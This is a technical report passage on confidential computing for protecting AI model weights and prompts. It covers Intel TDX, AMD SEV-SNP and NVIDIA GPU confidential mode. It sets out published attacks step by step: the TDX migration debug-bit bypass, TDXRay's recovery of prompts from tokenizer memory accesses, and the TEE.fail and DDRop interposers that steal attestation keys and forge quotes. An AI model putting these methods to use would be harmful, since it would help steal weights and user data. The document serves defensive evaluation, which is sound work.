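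When a VM migrates between ordinary servers, the hypervisors on both can read everything they copy. Under TDX, the module on the first server encrypts the VM's memory and settings and the module on the second decrypts them, so the hypervisors handle only encrypted data. Each server also runs a small confidential VM that checks the other server against a migration policy and exchanges the keys.

One of the settings determines whether the hypervisor may debug the VM, which gives it full access to the VM's memory. The module refuses to import a VM with debugging on, but Swidowski and colleagues found a way around this check:

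1. The receiving hypervisor starts the import and floods the processor with interrupts. Because an import takes a long time, the module pauses it so that the hypervisor can respond.
2. During the pause, the hypervisor calls the function for setting up a new VM. It asks for debugging and deliberately makes another setting invalid.
3. The function saves the debug setting, reaches the invalid one and stops with an error, but it does not undo the change.
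4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module does not check the debug setting again, so debugging stays on.

The hypervisor can then read the key for the incoming data and decrypt the VM's memory. An operator needs only one server, because it can act as both ends of the migration. The operator can start a migration, never finish it and keep reading memory while the VM runs. The team demonstrated the key theft on a single host.

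As with Mior's debugging attack on AMD, the operator can wait until the VM has passed attestation and received the key to the model weights.

Customers could protect themselves before Intel released a fix, because only VMs that allow migration were vulnerable and the attestation quote shows whether a VM allows it. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers. Anyone who uses live migration still has to check the migration policy after the update, since a lax policy could let a VM move to an unpatched server. They also have to check the program that enforces the policy, because TDX measures that program but does not require Intel to have signed it.

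### What access to the source code can show

With the source code, a reviewer can explain why a flaw exists, look for similar ones and sometimes show that an attack is impractical. For example, Swidowski and colleagues considered whether a hypervisor could export the same page twice under identical encryption settings to learn whether its contents had changed. The module uses a counter to prevent this, and they estimated that an attacker would need about 2,285 years to make the counter repeat.

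An audit cannot prove that no other flaws remain. The 2025 team checked a later version of a module that Google had already reviewed, and Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws that August. Intel employees found them in versions that contained the fixes for all five vulnerabilities Google had found. Intel does not say whether the faulty code existed at the time of Google's review.

The reviews also left out important parts of the TCB. Neither team examined the quoting enclave or had MCHECK's source code, and the 2025 team did not review the program that checks migrations because it was not ready. A customer therefore has some reason to trust the module that isolates the VM, but much less reason to trust the enclave that signs the quote.

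Swidowski and colleagues recommend rewriting the module from C to a language such as Rust that prevents most memory errors. The rewrite would not have stopped the migration flaw, which came from the order of operations. They also propose a way to switch off unused features for the whole server and report this in the quote. With it, a host that switched off migration could have shown customers that the attack was impossible there.

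### TDXRay and earlier side-channel attacks

The 2025 review also excluded attacks that infer a VM's secrets from its pattern of memory accesses. Intel does not promise that TDX prevents these attacks, although it has made some harder.

One such technique is single-stepping, in which the hypervisor interrupts the VM after every instruction and looks for side effects. The TDX module tries to detect this, and when it does, it lets the VM run a random number of instructions before the next interruption. TDXdown, a 2024 attack, slowed the processor so that the module's timing check no longer detected the interruptions. Intel then switched from timing to counting instructions.

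*TDXploit* defeated the new method in 2025 by using another VM, controlled by the attacker, to predict the random numbers. Its accuracy was over 99.99 percent, higher than without Intel's countermeasure. But each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, so running a million instructions this way would take about an hour, a delay that software in the targeted VM could notice.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, avoid single-stepping. The hypervisor uses two sources of information instead:

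- It asks the module to block some of the VM's pages, a feature that exists for tasks such as migration. When the VM touches a blocked page, the module tells the hypervisor which page it was. The hypervisor unblocks that page, lets the VM continue and waits for the next one.
- It then tries to read the VM's memory with the wrong key. It gets only the fixed pattern, but the processor behaves differently if the VM has recently used that memory. This reveals which 64-byte pieces of a page the VM used.

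The hypervisor can observe where the VM reads and writes, but not the data itself. For some programs, these locations are enough to reveal the data.

The team tested this on language-model inference. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, the lookup table stores different tokens at different addresses. An attacker who knows the table can recover a prompt from the addresses the tokenizer reads.

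The attacker first has to find the table. The researchers did this by sending their own prompts and watching which pages the VM used, which took about six hours for Llama 3.2. The table stays in place until the program restarts, and the attacker needs to observe each victim's prompt only once. The researchers tried to recover 500 questions from a public dataset and 500 invented personal profiles.

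| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For the questions, another language model, GPT-5-nano, picked out the prompt from the raw results. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

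The conditions favoured the attacker, because the VM had one processor core, ran a small model with about a billion parameters and handled one prompt at a time. On a busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once, the attacker would also have to separate them. A secret vocabulary would defeat the attack in its current form, but most companies build on public models with public vocabularies. Moving the model to a confidential GPU would not help, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU.

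TDXRay is a bigger threat to users' prompts than to model weights. A program normally reads a model's weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values, so watching the addresses reveals little about them. The attack could still expose weights if the software that decrypts them leaks its key. In a benchmark, TDXRay partially recovered the first byte of a key from an old version of AES in the OpenSSL library, though OpenSSL disables that version by default.

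In *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement named after the attack, Intel replied that software inside the VM can prevent the leak by avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD gives developers similar advice in its own *TDXRay* (2026).

This request is reasonable for a small encryption library, whose programmers already expect such attacks. It is much harder for an AI company to meet, since any program that handles a prompt could leak it. A fix for the tokenizer, at least, looks practical. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the lookup table with one whose access pattern does not depend on the token. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer. Eliminating the cache leaks would require changes to the hardware.

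This attack worked on three generations of Xeon processors without changing any software in the VM, so a valid quote does not rule it out. The quote can help only if the verifier's list of expected measurements is limited to software with a protected tokenizer.

### TCB recovery

When Intel fixes a flaw in the TDX module, it can use a process called TCB recovery to let verifiers identify machines that lack the fix. The quote includes a security version number for each component of the TCB, and Intel publishes signed reference data listing the versions it considers current. The verifier compares the two and gives the machine a status such as UpToDate or OutOfDate. AMD's customers have to find the minimum versions in advisories and enter them in their own policies.

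The two main advisories on the module in 2026 show how quickly a version can become outdated:

| Advisory | Flaws | Affected module versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Six: Google's five and one that Intel found | 1.5.20 and earlier; 2.0.12 and earlier |
| 11 August | Three, all of which Intel found | 1.5.28 and earlier; 2.0.16 and earlier |

In February, Intel (2026) rated the migration flaw as high severity. The worst of the August flaws, scored 7.0, involves improper authentication and could let an attacker gain privileges or read confidential information. Version 1.5.24 had fixed the problems Google found on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons but was vulnerable to the August flaws.

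Verifiers receive new reference data at different times. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, those that request early updates received the data for the February flaws on 10 February 2026, while those on the standard setting, the default, will not get it until 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier on the default setting can give a good status to a server that lacks the February fixes. The delay gives operators time to update thousands of machines, but an AI company that releases weights based on that status should request early updates.

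Verifiers also have to download fresh reference data at least every 30 days. Intel stops checking a processor for vulnerabilities when support ends, and it stops giving that processor positive results at the first TCB recovery after that.

The verifier's software can have flaws too. In another August advisory, Intel (2026) reported that its library for checking quotes left out security-relevant information. This appears to be a fault that Intel's guidance had already described. The list of advisories affecting a machine could be incomplete, even though the machine's UpToDate or OutOfDate status was correct. A policy that accepts some outdated machines, depending on which advisories apply, could therefore have accepted one with a flaw the policy was meant to exclude. Version 1.24 of the library fixed the problem.

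Even a correct status describes the machine only at the moment it produced the quote. Swidowski and colleagues note that a running VM receives no notice when the operator updates the TCB, or when a migration moves the VM to a server with a different one. If Intel updates the microcode while the server is running, new quotes do not show the change until the quoting enclave restarts. A key broker that checks a VM once and then hands over a long-lived key will not detect these changes, so it needs to request new quotes at regular intervals.

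## Devices on the memory bus: TEE.fail and DDRop

A verifier can use the version numbers in an Intel quote to check whether a server has the latest security fixes. In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had all of these fixes. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, to observe traffic on the memory bus that connects them. In September 2026, another team published DDRop, an attack whose interposer interferes with the traffic as well as observing it.

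In both attacks, the attacker controls the host's software and can open the server. The attacks exploit two gaps in the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic and does not guarantee freshness.

### Deterministic encryption

According to Intel (2026), its processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same block of data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. AMD's encryption has the same property.

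Someone who watches the bus can use this to build a dictionary. If a program stores either "approved" or "refused" at one address, the observer sees only two patterns there. Once the observer has matched each pattern to its word, perhaps by triggering a refusal, they can read every later decision without the key.

The method works best on data with few possible values. It is a poor way to copy model weights, because a block holds eight or sixteen of them, which gives far too many combinations to catalogue. Encryption keys are a better target, since encryption software often processes its secrets a few bits at a time. Programmers can try to protect a secret by mixing random data into it, but Intel warns that doing so once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The random data has to change with every write, which takes extra memory.

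Intel's fixed pattern and AMD's ciphertext hiding stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted bytes, but an interposer can still read them on the memory bus after they leave the processor.

### Why server processors lack freshness

Without freshness checks, the processor accepts an old encrypted value that an attacker has restored along with its checksum. The original version of Intel's SGX prevented this on desktop and laptop processors with counters that changed as programs wrote to protected memory, so old data no longer matched its counter. Further counters protected the first ones, in a tree whose top level stayed inside the chip, where a device on the bus could not reach it.

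Intel abandoned the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) gives the reasons. The processor had to fetch counters from several levels of the tree as well as the data, which slowed programs down, and the tree took up memory. Each additional level multiplied the amount of memory the tree could protect by eight.

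In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attribute Intel's use of deterministic encryption to its goal of increasing protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Under the old design, that increase would have required four more levels in the integrity tree. The old limit was too small for large AI models, since a 400 GB model is nearly 800 times that size.

The table shows the protections Intel lost against an attacker with physical access. It combines Johnson and colleagues' comparison with Intel's table for TDX.

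| Protection against physical attacks | Original SGX | TDX, logical integrity | TDX, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not from someone who keeps watching while the data changes. Cryptographic integrity stores its checksums in space that memory otherwise uses for error correction. This avoids extra traffic on the bus but leaves the server less able to correct memory errors.

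*SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes a server TEE that restores replay protection by letting the processor use data before verifying it, and reports that the design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative. However, existing servers cannot get such protection through an update. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine.

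### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded encrypted traffic and built a dictionary from it. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses, which let the attacker read and write protected memory. Intel (2025) confirms that both methods can be used against SGX's attestation keys.

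Battering RAM also defeats checks that a server makes only once, at start-up, such as the check for addresses that secretly lead to the same place in memory, which AMD records in its attestation reports. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch", according to its designers' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

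The device worked only with DDR4. According to SecurityWeek, the device's designers expected that someone could build a more advanced one for DDR5 because the underlying problem remained.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Gap it exploits | Technologies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Deterministic encryption | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Missing freshness | SGX, SEV-SNP |
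| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Deterministic encryption | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Missing freshness | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

Extending memory-bus attacks to DDR5 made them possible against TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. According to the TEE.fail team, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, this matters for AI because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs rely on these confidential VMs as their trust anchor.

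### TEE.fail: stealing the key that certifies attestation

Chuang and colleagues built their setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, while earlier research had put the price at about $170,000. The old equipment could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so the attack needed a slower memory bus, which made the attack easier to notice.

Their main target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small program that Intel has signed and that vouches for the attestation keys on each server. Both SGX and TDX depend on it. The theft of its private key works roughly like this:

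1. The attacker requests a signature and uses control of the operating system to make the relevant data cross the bus at a predictable time.
2. To sign, the enclave chooses a secret number and processes it in small groups of bits. Each group selects an entry from a table.
3. The selected entry crosses the bus in encrypted form. The attacker looks it up in a dictionary of encrypted table entries and learns that group of bits.
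4. From the complete secret number and the finished signature, the attacker calculates the private key.

A single signing operation was enough to recover the key, which lets an attacker certify new attestation keys and sign any quote on any computer, with no TEE running. The verifier gives the forged quote the status UpToDate because the stolen key belongs to a fully patched machine. TCB recovery cannot help because Intel has no fix to distribute.

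The forged quotes also undermined NVIDIA's attestation. The team could present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as its own. It then ran a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. An AI company that relied on these checks could have sent its model weights to an ordinary server, where the operator could copy them.

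Stronger protection for Intel's own enclaves would not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers took a key directly from the enclave of Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep contracts private. They used it to get the network's master key without needing Intel's signing keys.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM, even though the processors support ciphertext hiding. OpenSSL was using constant-time code, the kind of precaution that AMD and Intel recommend against TDXRay. Such code does not stop TEE.fail, which compares the encrypted data rather than the addresses a program uses. The attestation keys that TEE.fail describes stealing were all Intel's, so the AMD result is less damaging to remote customers.

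### DDRop: making writes disappear

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness. An interposer makes a memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old contents remain, and the processor later decrypts them as if they were current.

The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device runs at DDR5's full speed. An attacker needs only a few minutes at the server to install it and can do everything else through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

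On TDX, the attack begins with the page tables that the TDX module manages for each confidential VM. When the hypervisor asks for a new page for these tables, the module fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps its previous contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into usable entries. A VM that the attacker controls can then map its own memory to any physical address on the server. According to the team, this step works every time. Fabricked exploited a similar moment on AMD's processors.

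The researchers used this access in two ways. In the first, they switched a victim's VM to debug mode, which TDX normally forbids on production machines. The debug setting is one bit in the VM's control data, which the processor encrypts with a key the attacker cannot use. Whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the bit on. If the attempts are independent, at least one in five succeeds about 97% of the time. The hypervisor can then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original control data. The VM keeps running, and its attestation does not change.

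This worked only in logical integrity mode, the default. Cryptographic integrity blocks it because the checksum shows when data was written under another VM's key.

The other demonstration used a VM that belonged to the attacker and could contain any backdoor. The VM's control data uses the VM's own key, so the attacker can write exact values to it. The researchers replaced the VM's launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module issued a valid report containing the false measurement. Cryptographic integrity does not prevent this, because the VM's own key produces a correct checksum. The run-time registers should not be much of an obstacle either, since the attacker's start-up software can record the hashes that the verifier expects.

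For model weights, the forged measurement is a harder problem than the debug attack. A customer can protect a VM that already holds the weights against the debug attack by insisting on cryptographic integrity. But the operator can start a second, malicious VM, forge the expected measurement and request the weights again. A key broker that accepts any VM that passes attestation would release the key to it.

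The AMD results are less detailed. The team reports that DDRop can make SEV-SNP VMs use old encrypted data, but describes forged attestation only on TDX.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to researchers who used physical access to redirect memory addresses. Intel also still maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. Intel does not plan to assign CVE numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM, so a security team that tracks risks by CVE number could miss both.

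The manufacturers can fairly reply that they never promised this protection. Johnson and colleagues' 2021 comparison already listed SGX on servers as having no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. Intel's April 2026 table for TDX, which predates DDRop by five months, listed no freshness protection against physical attacks in either mode. The security company Fortanix had also told Intel by October 2025 about a potential attack in which an interposer replays old data.

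But customers can easily get a different impression of what confidential computing offers. The same 2021 paper describes server owners who would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the company running the chip can attach a device to it.

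De Meulemeester and colleagues name several people who could install an interposer: a technician, administrator or contractor with access to the server rack, or someone who plants a device or swaps a memory module while the server is in transit. Law enforcement could also compel an operator to give access. KU Leuven adds large-scale government surveillance. A company might want to protect its weights from these people, some of whom work for the operator that the technology is supposed to exclude.

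The disagreement is thus mainly about what the product is for. Intel sensibly advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. This means that customers still have to trust the operator's guards and technicians, even if they don't trust its software.

Manufacturers sell protection against physical attacks for other kinds of chip. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Versal is a separate product line from the EPYC processors that run confidential VMs.

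### Weights on a customer's premises and in a guarded data centre

Some customers want to run a model in their own building, perhaps because their data must not leave it. The AI company must then send its weights to a server the customer controls. A customer who wants to steal the weights can change the host's software, open the server and take as long as necessary. The device is cheap, and the DDRop team has published its designs and attack code, so the remaining obstacle is technical skill.

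Attestation cannot make up for this. A list of approved processors does not help, because the customer's own processor is on the list. Proof of the machine's location would only confirm that it is in the customer's building. With current processors, the AI company has to rely on contracts, inspections and tamper-evident hardware, or keep its most valuable models off such servers.

In a guarded data centre, the same attack needs an insider, a tampered delivery or a government order. The operator can restrict who opens a server, record each visit and inspect the memory modules. Confidential computing is still useful there because it is meant to exclude the much larger group of people who could attack the host remotely, for example by taking over the hypervisor, but who cannot attach an interposer.

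Good guards at one site, though, do not stop an attacker elsewhere from using TEE.fail on any suitable Intel server to sign forged quotes and send them to a key broker anywhere in the world. The broker therefore has to refuse processors outside the guarded building, as with the leaked seeds from EPYC Milan. Intel notes that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines use in attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors or checks on a machine's location.

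Such a list blocks a key stolen from an outside machine, but it does not stop an insider who installs DDRop on an approved server. For SL4, RAND requires the TEE to include protection against physical attack, which addresses this case. According to their manufacturers, neither SEV-SNP nor TDX provides that protection.

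## NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode: extending the protection to where the weights are used

Even if AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs had no flaws, they would not protect model weights on an ordinary GPU. A confidential VM does not let the GPU read its private memory, so the driver has to copy the weights into memory that the host can also read before it can load a model. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the host's administrators can read them through a base address register (BAR), a window that gives the processor access to a device's memory and controls.

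NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data on the PCIe bus and stops the host from reading most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA developed it from hardware that keeps users from copying films during playback. On Hopper and Blackwell servers, the operator usually assigns the GPU to a confidential VM by passthrough.

Customers can use the mode without changing most applications, but NVIDIA has published little about how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed its design on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its communication with the GPU, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some details remain uncertain, such as which processor inside the GPU handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents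 name different ones.

### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

To switch the mode on, the operator changes a setting stored on the GPU's board and resets the GPU, which also wipes its memory. Start-up then has five steps:

1. The GPU starts from code built permanently into the chip. This code is part of its root of trust, which NVIDIA moved onto the chip with the Hopper generation. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The driver supplies some of this firmware, but an altered copy would fail the check.
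2. The driver in the confidential VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up encrypted sessions. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that covers most of its memory.
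4. A verifier checks the GPU's attestation report.
5. Software in the VM marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept workloads.

To send weights to the GPU, software in the VM encrypts them in private memory and copies the result to a staging buffer that the host can read, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Data leaving the GPU takes the same route in reverse.

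Each channel also has a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host sends again. These transfers therefore have the freshness that memory encryption on server CPUs lacks. However, the counters can run out. NVIDIA (2025) warns that this crashes the application in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which cannot replace its keys while running, so the customer has to restart the VM to get new keys.

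*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a more direct method, in which two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, let the GPU read the VM's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link without a staging buffer. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support this. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and Linux gained only initial support for the new method in February 2026.

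Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, because they can reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a mode called devtools. The attestation report shows when devtools mode is on, which makes the standard check fail. But a GPU in this mode starts out marked as ready, so a customer who skipped attestation and relied on that mark could run a workload without full protection.

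### The GPU's attestation report

During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU a secret key that identifies it. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

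The report has room for 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware, and checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. A customer can run the verifier independently but still has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and decides which measurements are correct.

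### What the IBM study found exposed

Gu and colleagues tested a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential VM. They first checked how well the GPU hides its control registers by running a program on the host that tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the register window. Roughly 333,000 returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA needs some registers to remain visible so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not documented what most of them do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those still visible are harmless.

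The team then examined six paths between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Management commands | Unencrypted headers and queue positions; possibly the order of commands, or whether the GPU repeats or skips one |
| Memory transfers through the GPU's management processor | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing |
| Reports of memory errors | That a new error has occurred |
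| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Queue positions and completion signals for the channel that sets up the others |
| Commands to erase GPU memory | The commands themselves; completion signals, which the host could also alter |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The clearest leak was in the management commands. NVIDIA encrypts their contents but leaves a table of memory addresses readable, and the first entry in this table is the table's own address. An attacker can therefore find the table by scanning the host's memory for a page that begins with its own address. The attacker can then use the table to locate the command queues, whose headers can reveal the type of command the driver is sending.

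The host can also change the queue positions. It cannot forge a command without the session key, but Gu and colleagues think it may be able to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. They did not demonstrate a complete attack of this kind, and none of their tests recovered model weights.

CUDA is the most important path for weights, but it is the one about which Gu and colleagues could establish the least. They saw CUDA's software request the expected encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts weights on their way to the GPU. But they could not follow what it did with the keys, so their account of this path is partly informed speculation. They found no flaw in this path but could not rule one out.

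Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed headers and queue positions and making the timing of transfers less revealing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper mentions no reply. Newer drivers have two separate keys for erasing memory, although one was not yet in use.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

Hopper's confidential mode, in its original form, allows only one GPU per VM. An H100 in the IBM study's server had 80 GB of memory, so a 400 GB model would need at least five such GPUs just to hold its weights.

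NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight H100s or H200s and the four switches connecting them to one VM. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. To save time, this mode does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so someone who taps the links or switches could read the data passing through them. When a model is split across several GPUs, the links usually carry intermediate results rather than weights, so users' data is probably at greater risk than the weights.

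Blackwell has hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA did not support this at first. In August 2025, a confidential VM could still use only one B200. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight B200s or B300s with NVLink encryption. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum confirms that systems with eight B200s work with driver 590 (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*).

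Rubin, the third generation, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin NVL72 forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA also offers a bare-metal option, in which an AI company controls a dedicated machine instead of renting a VM.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

NVIDIA's marketing describes stronger protection for GPU memory than its technical documents do. *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, an introduction to the H100, says the protection blocks even "anyone with physical access to the servers". The company's current product page says models are encrypted while in use.

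Hopper restricts access to GPU memory but does not encrypt it. NVIDIA considers this safe against common physical tools because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, where an attacker cannot simply insert an interposer. Opening the package to probe the connections is outside the threat model. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

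*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) also describes Blackwell's HBM as access-controlled but unencrypted. Its experiments did not include a Blackwell GPU, so the evidence is weaker than for Hopper. But NVIDIA's release notes are consistent with this description. They mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell model with memory chips outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the connections more easily.

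NVIDIA describes Rubin's memory as protected but does not say that the HBM is encrypted. Customers should assume it is not until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

| GPU and mode | GPUs in one protected system | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Not available | Access-controlled |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Access-controlled |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Access-controlled, on the available evidence |
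| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | 1 in the August 2025 release | Not available | Encrypted |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the security domain | "Protected"; encryption unconfirmed |

### Tying the GPU's evidence to the CPU's

The CPU issues an attestation report for the VM, and the GPU issues a separate one for itself. A verifier that checks each report separately can confirm that both are genuine, but not that the VM and GPU are in the same computer. TEE.fail exploited this gap by passing off a GPU attestation from another computer as one from the attacker's own.

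The Greek security firm CENSUS tried to tie the two together on Google Cloud, using an early-access VM with Intel TDX and an H100. Intel's attestation service offers a combined check, but according to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), compatibility problems kept it from working there. The firm therefore built its own chain:

1. The client sends a random number to a program in the VM.
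2. The program creates a key and a certificate. It puts the random number and a hash of the certificate into the VM's TDX quote.
3. The client checks the quote's signature and measurements, the random number and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other side uses the same certificate. It now knows that it is communicating with the VM described in the quote.
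5. The program checks that the GPU is ready and not in devtools mode. It then has the GPU attested and returns a signed result, which the client checks against its own policy.
6. The client uploads its workload over the same connection.

This worked, but the link between the CPU and the GPU depends on software. The program in the VM chooses the random number for the GPU's report, so the client relies on that program to request a new report from the attached GPU. The measurements in the quote are the client's evidence that the program will do this. But an attacker who compromised the program after start-up could make it forward a report from a different GPU.

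CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption while the GPU still reported correct firmware. The customer therefore has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation. One way is to use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk's contents against a known hash, which the VM's measurements must include.

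During the test, a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM's kernel, so customers cannot always install the latest version immediately. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service. The firm recommends that clients compare the service's answer with the original quote, since they would otherwise be trusting the service instead of the hardware.

NVIDIA's attestation service now checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together before a customer releases any keys. Customers no longer have to build a chain like CENSUS's, though the service could still accept a forged CPU measurement.

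### Why the GPU cannot make up for a broken CPU

The confidential VM controls the GPU and holds the session keys in its own memory. An attacker who takes over the VM can therefore command the GPU to send back the weights. The GPU would encrypt them before sending, but the attacker could decrypt them with the session keys. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

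The attacks on AMD and Intel processors therefore threaten weights on the GPU as well. For example, an operator who used Mior or DDRop to gain access to the VM's memory could look for the session keys there, or copy the weights while the VM was loading them. The GPU would still produce a valid attestation report, because nobody had changed its firmware.

A customer must also check which CPU protection is in use. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an AMD processor must support SEV, while SEV-SNP is only recommended. But the original SEV lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, so a key broker that releases valuable weights should require SEV-SNP.

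The dependence matters most on a customer's own premises. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights there. If such a server has an AMD or Intel processor with DDR5 memory, the customer could attach a device like DDRop's to the CPU's memory without touching the GPU.

NVIDIA also makes the CPUs in the Vera Rubin rack. The published attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX do not apply directly to these Vera processors, but researchers have had less time to look for flaws in Vera. The GPUs' security would still depend on whatever software controls them.

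### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is designed to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Programs normally place a model's weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, which makes them easier for a thief to reassemble. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights among 2 MB pages. It also fills unused PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow copying.

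Jain and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. Their attacker might control another machine or GPU, or tap the PCIe bus. This is nearly the opposite of confidential computing's threat model. A dishonest operator who controls the host could read the list of where each page belongs.

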